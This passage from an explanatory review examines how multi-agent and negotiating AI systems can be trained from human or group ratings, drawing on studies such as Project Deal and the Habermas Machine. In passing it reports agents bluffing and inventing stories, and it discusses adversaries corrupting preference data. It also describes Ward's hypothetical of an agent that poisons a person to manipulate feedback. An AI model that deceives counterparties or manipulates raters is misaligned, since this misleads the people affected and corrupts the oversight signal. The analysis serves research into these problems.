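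In Reference, random play alone produced all of the improvement. Two expert games are often about equally good, so comparing them reveals little about what makes a game good. The reward model can also learn to recognise a habit of expert teams, such as a typical opening, instead of the behaviour that earns points. In Spread, the mixture hardly mattered. In Tag, which requires precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

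The method also worked less well with larger teams. In Spread, the trained agents' lead over randomly moving agents shrank as the team grew, and with seven agents the random agents did better.

### When some of the comparisons are false

Real comparisons will include mistakes and perhaps deliberate tampering. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can read the whole dataset and arbitrarily change a fraction $\epsilon$ of its items, including the trajectories themselves. Its algorithms set aside the comparisons that fit worst when estimating the rewards, and then choose strategies cautiously.

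The damage the attacker can do depends on coverage. If the honest data cover every kind of behaviour, the guaranteed upper bound on the Nash gap grows almost in proportion to the corrupted fraction $\epsilon$. If they cover only an equilibrium and its one-sided deviations, the bound grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reducing corruption from 4% to 1% cuts the part of the bound due to corruption by about three quarters under full coverage, but only by half under the narrower coverage. Broad data therefore protect against tampering as well as filling gaps in the comparisons.

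Finding a Nash equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation, so Nika's team also offer a faster algorithm that looks for a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly coordinated by a shared signal, that no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore. The faster algorithm keeps the $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ dependence.

These guarantees weaken quickly as interactions grow longer. With one-sided coverage, doubling the number of steps multiplies the main part of the limit by almost six. The theorem for full coverage has a term that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and at 13 steps the exponential factor exceeds 400,000. These limits describe the worst case, and an actual system might do much better, but the paper has no experiments to test this.

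The guarantee also doesn't cover the important case where one agent's rater misreports every time, perhaps to gain influence. Each item contains the answers for all agents, so every item would then count as corrupt under the definition, and the guarantee requires $\epsilon$ to be below one half.

### A separate teacher for each agent

One rater may not be able to follow a whole team at once. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each agent its own "teacher". The teacher compares short segments of play, 3 to 20 steps long, and judges only how well its agent contributed. The method, MAGPIE, also gives each agent its own reward model and trains the team on the sum of the models' outputs.

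The proof that this leads to an equilibrium depends on strong assumptions. A teacher must prefer a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change improves the true result for the team, so it judges service to a common goal and not the agent's own interests. Whenever a change benefits agent $i$, the gain must also exceed the total harm to the others:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\Delta R_j > -\Delta R_i$$

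Here $\Delta R_j$ is the change in agent $j$'s total reward. This assumption is plausible on an assembly line but fails in ordinary haggling. When the buyer can pay 11,000 euros, the seller gains 1,100 euros by bluffing and the bluff costs the buyer the same amount, so the gain doesn't exceed the harm.

Adding agents' rewards also requires a common scale. Mu and colleagues show that comparisons identify an agent's reward only up to a multiplier and a constant, but their next theorem uses the same multiplier for every agent. With real raters, each agent's scale would partly reflect how consistent its rater is. If one agent's rater prefers outcome A to outcome B 88% of the time and another's prefers B to A 73% of the time, the logistic formula gives reward differences of about 2 points and 1 point. The first agent's preference then counts twice as much in the sum, even if the choice matters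 equally to both agents.

Mu's team tested MAGPIE on Spread, Reference, a related communication task and a simulated phone factory. In the factory, three agents set the speeds of component mounting, assembly and testing. MAGPIE performed nearly as well as an algorithm trained on the true reward in all four tasks. However, hand-written rules simulated the teachers. The assembly teacher's rule, for instance, added points for finished phones and deducted points for overflowing buffers and energy use. Writing such a rule is close to writing a reward function, the task that preferences are supposed to replace.

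MAGPIE also beat methods that learn from one judgement of the whole team. But the researchers simulated an overloaded rater by giving those methods a random answer whenever the agents' preferences conflicted. The comparison therefore rests on the assumption that people judge teams badly, so it isn't evidence that they do.

### Long conversations, tired raters and bad equilibria

None of these experiments involved human raters or conversations between language models, and Zhang and colleagues leave language models to future work. The amount of data alone would be an obstacle. For the Reference task, they used about 384,000 pairs of trajectories, each 26 steps long. Each pair needs a judgement for each of the two agents, so human raters would have to make about 768,000 judgements. That would cost at least $768,000 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more each. A negotiation also takes far longer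 to read than a few moving dots take to watch, and tired raters make more mistakes. A pretrained language model might need fewer comparisons, but these studies don't include an estimate of how many.

Shorter segments would reduce the work, but they could bring back the fault of single-reply ratings. If a segment of the van sale ends just after the bluff, the seller's teacher doesn't see the buyer walk away.

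Coverage is harder still, because an agent in a conversation can write any message, whereas a game piece has only a handful of moves. The theorems avoid this by assuming that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, so raters need to see every relevant feature but not every action. No such list of features exists for language. A developer could instead make one agent bluff, stall, reveal a secret or concede early while the others behave normally, and ask raters to compare the results with ordinary conversations. This seems to be the most practical lesson of the coverage theorem, and simulated agents could produce the conversations cheaply. This method would still miss tactics that nobody thought of, such as telling a partner that scissors beat rock, which a model learned to do during training in Trust-and-Split.

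Even with perfect data, a method that seeks an equilibrium can produce a poor result. Game 1 is a prisoner's dilemma, so such a method will teach both agents to choose B. Seeking a coarse correlated equilibrium leads to the same result. In games with several equilibria, a Nash gap of zero doesn't distinguish a good one from a bad one.

Keeping a separate reward model for each agent lets the developer try another rule without asking the raters again. In Game 1, maximising either the sum of the payoffs or the worse-off player's payoff would favour "both A". But any rule that compares the agents' totals needs a common scale, which the raters' choices don't supply. Agents trained to choose A would also remain exploitable by a partner that chooses B.

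## Project Deal and the ratings of people represented by agents

Programs supplied the preferences in those experiments, but in a real negotiation the obvious judge is the client, who knows what the agent was supposed to achieve. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) helps show how much clients' judgements reveal. For one week in December 2025, Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf, and the employees then rated the results. The experiment used finished models and did not train them. People with a weaker agent got measurably worse deals, but their ratings barely differed from those of people with a stronger one.

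### Four versions of one market

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they wanted, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Everyone had a budget of $100, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the employees couldn't intervene or approve a deal.

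Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In runs A and D, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants could watch runs A and B, but they didn't know how the runs differed or which one was real.

The survey then showed participants their results from all four runs, asked them to rank the four bundles of purchases and sales, and asked how fair and satisfying the individual deals were. They learned that run A was the real one only after the survey, and then met to exchange the goods. Of the 69 participants, 61 answered the ranking question and 52 finished the survey.

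### Worse terms, similar ratings

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Each deal has two sides, so the average person took part in about five. The mixed markets show what difference the model made. In the table, a p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
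|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| People who ranked their Opus run higher | 17 of 28 | 0.345 |

The price gaps are large for a market with a median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates compare sales of the same item, but the agents chose which deals to make, so part of the gap could come from Opus finding better opportunities.

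Participants also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7. A score at either end meant that the deal wronged one of the two sides, and 4 was the midpoint. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, so both were almost exactly in the middle.

The ranking covers the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. If each of them had tossed a coin, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11, in either direction, would be

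$$2\sum_{k=17}^{28}\binom{28}{k}\frac{1}{2^{28}} \approx 0.345$$

Chance alone would produce such a split about one time in three. The result would have passed the usual 5% significance threshold only if at least 20 of the 28 had agreed.

### What a reward model would learn

If a developer trained a reward model on these answers, the Bradley-Terry formula would turn the 17-to-11 split into a lead of $\ln(17/11)$, or about 0.44 points, for the Opus runs. Opus should lead if the client wants better terms, but 28 rankings are too few to distinguish this lead from zero. The fairness ratings would give Opus no lead, so training an agent on them would not favor selling the bike for $65.

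More data would solve part of this problem. If 61% of all clients preferred their Opus run, a survey of about 170 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Reward models routinely learn from noisy choices like these because the errors average out.

Errors in ratings don't average out when the raters lack the relevant information. A seller who sees only a sale at $38 can't tell that another agent would have got $65, and collecting ratings from more sellers in that position wouldn't reveal the difference. Fairness ratings of individual deals also omit every deal that an agent failed to make, and Haiku's clearest disadvantage was that it completed about two fewer deals per person. Only the ranking of whole bundles could reflect those missing deals.

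### Reasons the ratings may have looked flat

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people noticed nothing. The true share who would prefer their Opus run could plausibly be between about 42% and 76%. For satisfaction, the reported p-value implies a difference between roughly 0.3 points in Haiku's favour and 0.7 in Opus's, so it could be large enough for clients to care about.

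The stakes were also small. Worse prices cost about $2.50 per deal, so someone with five deals would have lost around $13, which is easy to overlook in a bundle that includes a snowboard or a day with a colleague's dog. The participants had volunteered, worked for the company that made the agents, and were trading with colleagues. One told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", so a lower price could have been part of a good result for that person.

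The fairness question also had little to do with how well an agent had served its client, because it didn't cover whether a better deal was possible. If the seller would have accepted $35 for the bike and the buyer would have paid $70, then both $38 and $65 left each side better off, and a reasonable person could call either price fair. As in the van sale, the higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so a rater who cares about both has no obvious reason to prefer it.

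Averaging makes the scale even harder to interpret. If half of an agent's deals score 2 and half score 6, the average is 4, although every deal was lopsided. Stronger bargaining could produce this pattern. If low scores mean unfair to the seller and high scores mean unfair to the buyer, an agent that overcharges as a seller and underpays as a buyer might average 5 on its sales and 3 on its purchases, for an overall average of 4.

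Many deals would also have counted towards both averages, because with agents assigned at random, about half the deals in the mixed markets should have had Opus on one side and Haiku on the other.

A developer therefore couldn't use the raw fairness score as a reward, because the highest score marks a deal that is unfair to one party. The distance from the middle works better:

$$r = -|f-4|$$

With this reward, a rating of 2 or 6 loses two points and a rating of 4 loses none. This reward would steer agents away from deals that look lopsided, but any price that seemed normal to the raters would get the highest possible reward.

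### Points and satisfaction in other negotiations

Researchers studying human negotiation have long measured people's impressions alongside the terms they agree to. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) called these impressions subjective value, which includes feelings about the outcome, the process and the relationship with the other side. A price doesn't directly measure these feelings, so a gap between ratings and money doesn't always mean the rater is mistaken.

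In *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), 846 people played campsite neighbours in 1,030 written negotiations over extra food, water and firewood. Each pair divided three packages of each item. A package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a person, depending on their assigned priorities, and every point earned a small bonus. Afterwards, people rated their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent on five-point scales.

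In the 396 dialogues that the team analysed closely, the correlation between points and satisfaction was 0.376, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures followed a bell curve, the probability that the higher scorer of two random participants was also the more satisfied would be

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(0.376)}{\pi}\approx 0.62$$

That is close to the 61% who ranked their Opus run higher in Project Deal, although the campsite negotiators knew exactly what every item was worth and had done the bargaining themselves. The larger sample shows that such ratings carry some information about results but also depend on much else.

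People who made small talk or volunteered that they didn't need an item tended to be more satisfied and better liked. Those who complained about fairness or invoked other people's needs tended to get lower ratings and fewer points. These are correlations, so a negotiation that was already going badly may have prompted the complaints. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition between AI negotiators in which warmer agents got better objective outcomes than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals.

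Some campsite negotiators were satisfied with a poor score because they found their partner's arguments convincing. Chawla and colleagues suggest that this could still count as a successful negotiation. But if an agent is trained on its client's satisfaction and also reports back to that client, it could learn to explain a bad deal persuasively instead of getting a better one.

When people choose how much to delegate, they can also prefer an option that gives worse results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with a different form of AI help in each of three games. An "advisor" suggested offers, a "coach" commented on the player's own offers, and a "delegate" traded on the player's behalf. Although 44% preferred the advisor and only 19% the delegate, the delegate was the only form that significantly raised the group's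 total gain. Players with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions, even though those suggestions would have created more joint value than the players' own offers. The players may have valued control for its own sake, but training on their preferences would then reward control as well as good trading.

### Accepted deals that both sides could improve

Offering people a better deal is a stronger test of whether they recognise a good one. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, ran this test with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. One person in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it.

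In half of the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence after they had agreed, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The revised deal kept the original price in 73 of the 75 and added terms such as a payment date or help transferring the domain. Only 12 of the original agreements had included any terms besides the price.

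People who could receive a revised deal rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the other group. Fairness ratings rose from 4.84 to 5.55. Unlike the survey in Project Deal, this one found a clear difference, but its participants had negotiated for themselves, and those who could receive a revised deal had seen the old and new terms side by side.

The experiment doesn't establish how much the new terms were worth, because nobody scored the agreements in points. The control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from the offer's win-win framing. Acceptance is somewhat better evidence than the ratings, since each person could keep the original deal and had been told that their bonus depended on the benefits of the final deal.

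The survey also suggests that people can't reliably judge how satisfied the other side is. In the control group, people rated their own satisfaction at 4.90 on average but guessed 5.64 for the other side. Buyers and sellers answered the same questions, so accurate guesses would also have averaged about 4.90. A reward model that learned the counterparty's welfare from the client's guesses would overestimate it.

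### Giving raters something to compare

The simplest remedy would be to show clients what another agent would have achieved. Anthropic did a version of this by showing participants all four bundles before they ranked them. But the bundles contained different purchases and sales, and a person who got a book they liked in one run might reasonably overlook a worse price on a lamp. Showing the two bike sales side by side would isolate the effect of the bargaining.

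If only the seller's agent changes between the two records, the pair also shows a one-sided deviation, the kind of data Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires. Parallel markets can produce many such pairs as long as the developer controls all the agents. With an outside partner, the alternative deal has to be simulated, and if the simulated buyer is too generous, a good sale would look like a failure.

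Clients' own price limits provide another yardstick. In one analysis, Anthropic measured how much of the gap between a seller's asking price and minimum price the agent had captured. For a sale at price $P$, with asking price $a$ and minimum $m$, this is

$$\frac{P-m}{a-m}$$

If the bike's owner had asked for $75 and would have accepted $35, the sale at $65 would score 0.75 and the one at $38 would score 0.08. A survey could show this score before asking for a rating. But if a seller asks for an unrealistic price, even a good agent gets a low score.

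The client is still needed to provide information that prices don't include. One agent in Project Deal bought its client a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase would look ordinary in a ledger, and only the client could say whether he had any use for a second snowboard.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gathered some of this information in advance. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and ranked ten books themselves. Their agents then traded the books. An agent's ranking agreed with its client's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

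Because the clients had stated their preferences separately, Anthropic could distinguish an agent that misunderstood its client from one that traded badly. A single satisfaction score would have combined the two faults. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, so training on that score might have changed how the agents bargained when the problem was the interview.

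Ratings could also cover how an agent behaved. While arranging a day with a dog, an agent in Project Deal invented a story about moving into a new home. The story didn't affect the terms, so a client who saw only the result had no reason to object. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) recommends separately evaluating an agent's results, its methods and its fit with the client's intentions. For a training signal, this means showing clients the important messages as well as the terms, particularly when training agents to bargain harder may have taught them to bluff.

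A seller could judge a sale much better after learning the most the buyer would have paid, but revealing that would betray the buyer, especially if the two might trade again. A confidential intermediary like the one in Yang and Nyarko's experiment avoids this by using both sides' secrets to draft an alternative and showing them only the draft. Each side then chooses between the old deal and the new one, and that choice is a preference comparison. The choices have to stay private and separate. In nine of the 75 pairs, one person wanted the revision and the other didn't, which a single label for the pair would have hidden.

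## Groups that rate or vote on what affects them all

A client who rates an agent's deal judges it only from their own side. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead asked everyone in a group for a judgement and combined the answers with a fixed rule. They used this kind of signal to train one model to draft statements for people who disagree and another to share out money. Both models beat human competitors in the groups' votes. But the outcome depends on the rule, who belongs to the group and whether people report honestly.

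### A statement for people who disagree

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) divided 3,211 people in the UK into 746 small groups. The members of each group wrote short opinions on the same political question. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then drafted statements meant to win the whole group's agreement. Members rated each draft from 1 to 7 for quality and, separately, for how much they agreed with it.

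The team used the quality scores to choose examples for the drafting model to imitate. They ignored agreement at this stage so that the model would keep producing drafts with different positions. They then used the agreement scores to train a reward model. Each person scored six drafts, which gives up to 15 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model learned to use the person's written opinion to predict which draft in each pair they preferred. It can therefore give the same draft a high score for one group member and a low score for another, whereas an ordinary reward model predicts the scores of a single typical rater.

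For a new group, the system writes 16 drafts, predicts every member's score for each one and picks the draft with the highest average. The scores are averaged only at this last step, so a developer can replace the average with another welfare function without retraining anything.

In one of the published examples, three people answered the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The first was happy with the higher limits but wanted lower and better-enforced ones in built-up areas. The second wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. Suppose the reward model predicted these scores for three drafts:

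| Draft | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all limits as they are | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Lower all limits | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Keep the limits, enforce them near schools and teach drivers about pollution | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5.7 |

The compromise wins with an average of 5.7. The scores are invented, but the system's real statement for these three people was much like this draft. It weakened the second person's demand for lower limits to a call for educating drivers.

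In tests with new groups, people preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion by another member 65% of the time. Members had disagreed about the question in about half of the rounds, and in 41% of those, everyone agreed at least somewhat with at least one of the model's statements.

For some drafts, the researchers secretly left out the opinions of one or two members. Those members agreed with the result less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the particular people consulted, and members were not agreeing just because the writing was pleasant. The included members' scores alone would not have revealed the lower agreement among those left out.

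### From average scores to a simulated election

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) develops the system further and names it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The experiments involved 5,734 people. The new version still writes 16 drafts and predicts each member's opinion of them, but it uses only the order in which each member would rank them. Members can also criticise the winning statement, after which the system writes revised versions and selects one.

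The machine combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts by majority. A draft that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the victories. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16.

With the scores in the table, the compromise beats each of the other drafts by two votes to one. Now suppose the first person slightly prefers keeping all limits, so their scores of 6 and 7 are swapped. The compromise still has the highest average, at 5.3 to 5.0, but two of the three people now rank "keep all limits" first, so it wins the election even though the second person gives it a 1. Rankings avoid the doubtful assumption that one person's 6 means the same as another's, but they discard how strongly each person feels, so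 a bare majority can get its first choice however much the minority dislikes it.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler's team formed 75 groups of six and appointed one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words to 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the team corrected for length. The machine's advantage was modest, and professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs.

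The critiques also helped. Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might favour a text because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran a further test with 50 groups. After writing their critiques, members ranked new statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They tended to prefer the statements that drew on their critiques.

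### Less division, but in whose favour?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share of a group from the larger camp's. A group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. After the discussions, this score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no change, so the effect didn't come from exposure to other views alone.

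The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to the minority. They converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. With the majority's opinion at 0 and the minority's at 1, the average first statement was at 0.29. This matched the minorities' average share of their groups, which was 29%. After the critiques, the average rose to 0.36, giving minorities more weight than their share.

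The drafts probably explain much of the difference between this result and the speed-limit election, in which the minority got nothing. On the same line, 96% of the group statements fell between the group's most extreme opinions, so the simulated voters were mostly choosing among compromises. If the drafting model wrote more partisan statements, the same voting rule could select winners that are harsher on the minority.

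While the statements moved towards the minority, people's own views tended to move towards the majority. It is hard to tell whether they had learned something or given in. The team found no sign that groups moved further when more of the statements leaned towards the majority, but a system trained to win endorsement could still learn to persuade. The system also doesn't check facts, so it can repeat a group's mistakes in the statement it writes.

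*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler's team reply that a statement can set out a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they found the process fair. Their training signal doesn't distinguish this kind of endorsement from actual agreement.

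Members also rate only the text of a statement, before anyone has acted on it, so they can't penalise an agent that later ignores the agreement or bluffs while carrying it out. A developer could apply the same method to finished interactions by asking everyone involved to rank several joint trajectories. But a majority vote can't resolve a disagreement between only two parties, such as the one the seller and the richer buyer would have about the bluff in the van sale.

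### People who are not in the room

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. The groups discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. The machine's statements were about as popular as before, and the groups again became less divided.

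A representative sample gives absent citizens a kind of indirect vote, but it can't represent everyone affected. After the discussions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. People abroad who hoped to enter had no say, although the policy would affect them most.

Participants' attention is another limit, because they have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. More people could then take part, but each representative would have to model its client accurately, and the agents in Anthropic's book exchange often misjudged the people they represented.

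### Players who vote on how to share money

The other main case, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), used an investment game in which four people played ten rounds with money at stake. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive an equal number each, between 2 and 10. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before a "referee" divides it among the players.

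The researchers compared a learned referee with three rules from political philosophy. Suppose the wealthier player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund then holds 17 coins and grows to 27.2. The last column shows how many real players voted for the learned rule against each rival, across all the starting amounts.

| Rival rule | Wealthier player receives | Each other player receives | Votes for the learned rule |
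|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66% |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 55% |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so contributions decline over time. The libertarian rule solves this problem but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the wealthier player in the example ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the five they kept, but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. When wealthy players contribute less, the fund has less for everyone.

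Training the referee took far more votes than people could supply. Koster's team first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. These virtual players also voted, and their votes depended on each player's total payout divided by the coins that player received per round. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are these totals under two rules, the probability of voting for rule A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4(x_A-x_B)}}$$

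A simulated player therefore votes for rule A about 80% of the time if it earns them one round's worth of coins more than the other rule. That means 4 more coins for a player who gets 4 per round, and 10 more for a player who gets 10. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the referee to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, its strongest rival. Each of the 10,000 updates used 2,048 simulated votes, for a total of about 20 million. Real people then played under both the learned rule and a rival rule before voting.

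### Who gained under the winning rule

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. Compared with the libertarian rule, it shifts money from the wealthy player to poorer players who contribute. Players who contribute little and hope to live off the others lose the most.

The learned rule lost its lead when inequality was greatest. When the other three players received only 2 coins each, it won 43.5% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, according to Koster and colleagues. In the same study, the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they expected to leave them better off. These votes therefore mostly measure self-interest, and only partly a shared view of fairness.

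With three poorer players and one wealthy one, a referee could try to win votes by paying only the majority. Koster's team trained a second learned referee with simulated players that pursued their own returns instead of imitating people. When starting amounts were unequal, this referee neglected the wealthy player, who soon stopped contributing, leaving everyone with less to share. Overall, 57% of real players preferred the referee trained with imitations of people.

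The wealthy player had some protection from the majority because the fund needed that player's coins. Outsiders, or a minority with nothing to withhold, would have no such protection. Koster's team acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest adding safeguards to the objective, much as laws protect minority rights.

The team trained 61 former players as human referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won, which gave them a similar goal. The learned rule won 62% of the votes against them. The referees were more reluctant to give the wealthy player a low payout, and they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

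### When the total and the ratings disagree

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work on learned auctions and taxes. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the investment game, studies a shared resource that can run out. A manager hands out units from a pool of 200 to four players, who can keep their units or return some, and returned units grow by 40%. This time the researchers trained the manager on the total that all players kept over the whole game instead of on votes.

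Equal handouts usually emptied the pool. When handouts were proportional to what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. The trained manager excluded such players for only a few rounds and then gave them a generous handout. Players kept about 150% more in total under the trained manager than under proportional handouts, and the total was split more equally among them.

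The team then wrote a simple rule that imitates the manager. With $R$ units in the pool, a player who returned $c_i$ units in the previous round receives

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, $w$ is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 180 units, $w$ is about 0.1, so the handouts depend almost entirely on what each player returned.

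A retrained manager produced a higher total than this rule but more inequality. Players clearly preferred the simple rule and called it fairer and easier to understand. However, the researchers had told players how the simple rule worked but only the manager's general aim. This difference may account for some of the preference, and a manager trained on such ratings might learn to be easy to explain as well as to share well.

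### Raters who exaggerate

When ratings decide what a model does, people have a reason to misreport them. Most training methods have no safeguard against this, but the voting procedure in the 2022 investment game removed the incentive. The chance of playing the final rounds under a rule equalled that rule's share of the votes. Each of the four votes therefore added 25 percentage points to a rule's chance, and voting for the less-liked rule could only lower a voter's chance of playing under the one they preferred.

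Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed labellers who each supply comparisons and want the final model to suit their own preferences. Suppose five labellers' true weights on bluntness in a model's replies are 1, 1, 1, 2 and −2. A model that follows the average, 0.6, becomes blunter. If the fifth labeller instead reports −10, the average falls to −1 and the model becomes less blunt.

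The labeller can exaggerate a preference without writing down any number. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with a weight of −2 on bluntness would still choose the blunter of two otherwise equal replies 12% of the time. A labeller with that weight who never chooses the blunter reply appears to dislike bluntness far more than they do. Kleine Buening's team prove that in the worst case a single strategic labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

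Any training method that ensures labellers can never gain by misreporting their preferences can also end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare, where $k$ is the number of labellers. For five people, that is 20%. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. Under this theorem, a voting rule that nobody can gain by manipulating must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

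The proposed remedy leaves a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeller's weights, along with a range of values that fit the data, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in the range. In the example, the median is 1 whether the fifth labeller reports −2 or −10. Labellers can still overstate a preference without harming themselves, but the result no longer moves in step with one person's exaggeration. If each labeller supplies four times as many comparisons, the guaranteed limit on what anyone can gain by lying halves.

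The method assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently. This often fails in a negotiation, since raising the price the seller receives also raises what the buyer pays. Using the median also raises a moral problem, because a rule that ignores exaggerated harm also ignores real harm of the same size. If the true weights for a blunter model are 1, 1, 1, −10 and −10, two people would suffer badly from it. The average is −3.4, but the median is still 1.

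### Agents that interfere with other people's feedback

Using the median also assumes that each report comes from the labeller's own preferences. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) argues that agents may have reason to change those reports. An agent that can influence what another person tells their own assistant can change what that assistant learns to do.

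In Ward's example, two people each have an AI agent that makes vaccines. The people want different proportions of two vaccine types, and each agent has to learn what its own person wants from what that person says. One agent can poison the other agent's person, who then gives no feedback. The other agent never learns what its person wanted, so production may end up closer to what the first agent's person prefers.

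As a remedy, Ward suggests building agents to assume that all people want similar things. An agent could then learn about its own person's wishes from the other person's feedback too, so silencing the other person would destroy useful information. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this works only until the agent has learned enough, and it can then manipulate freely. Ward largely agreed and suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer. The assumption may also be false, and it could encourage an agent to interrogate people for information.

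The argument is theoretical, and Ward didn't test it on trained agents. But it applies directly to interactions that all participants rate. An agent whose reward includes the counterparty's rating can raise that rating by offering a better deal, or by flattering the counterparty and hiding the alternatives. Collecting ratings in private would stop agents from pressuring people while they answer, but it wouldn't undo what an agent had led them to believe during the negotiation.

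## Whose welfare the raters should score

A majority can vote for a rule that neglects everyone else, and a client can be pleased with a deal that hurts someone outside it. A developer who collects ratings of whole interactions therefore has to tell the raters whose gains and losses to count. Four instructions cover most of the plausible answers:

- Score how much the client gained.
- Score how well both sides did.
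- Score the effects on everyone, including outsiders.
- Score conduct, such as honesty and promise-keeping, and leave the terms to the parties.

### Four deals for a restaurant

Suppose a restaurant's agent is negotiating with a delivery company's agent. The restaurant is the client, the company is the counterparty, and the neighbours are outsiders. Each number is how much better or worse off a party would be than with no deal, so no deal is worth zero to all of them.

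| Deal | Restaurant | Delivery company | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: daytime deliveries at a very low fee | 9 | 1 | 0 |
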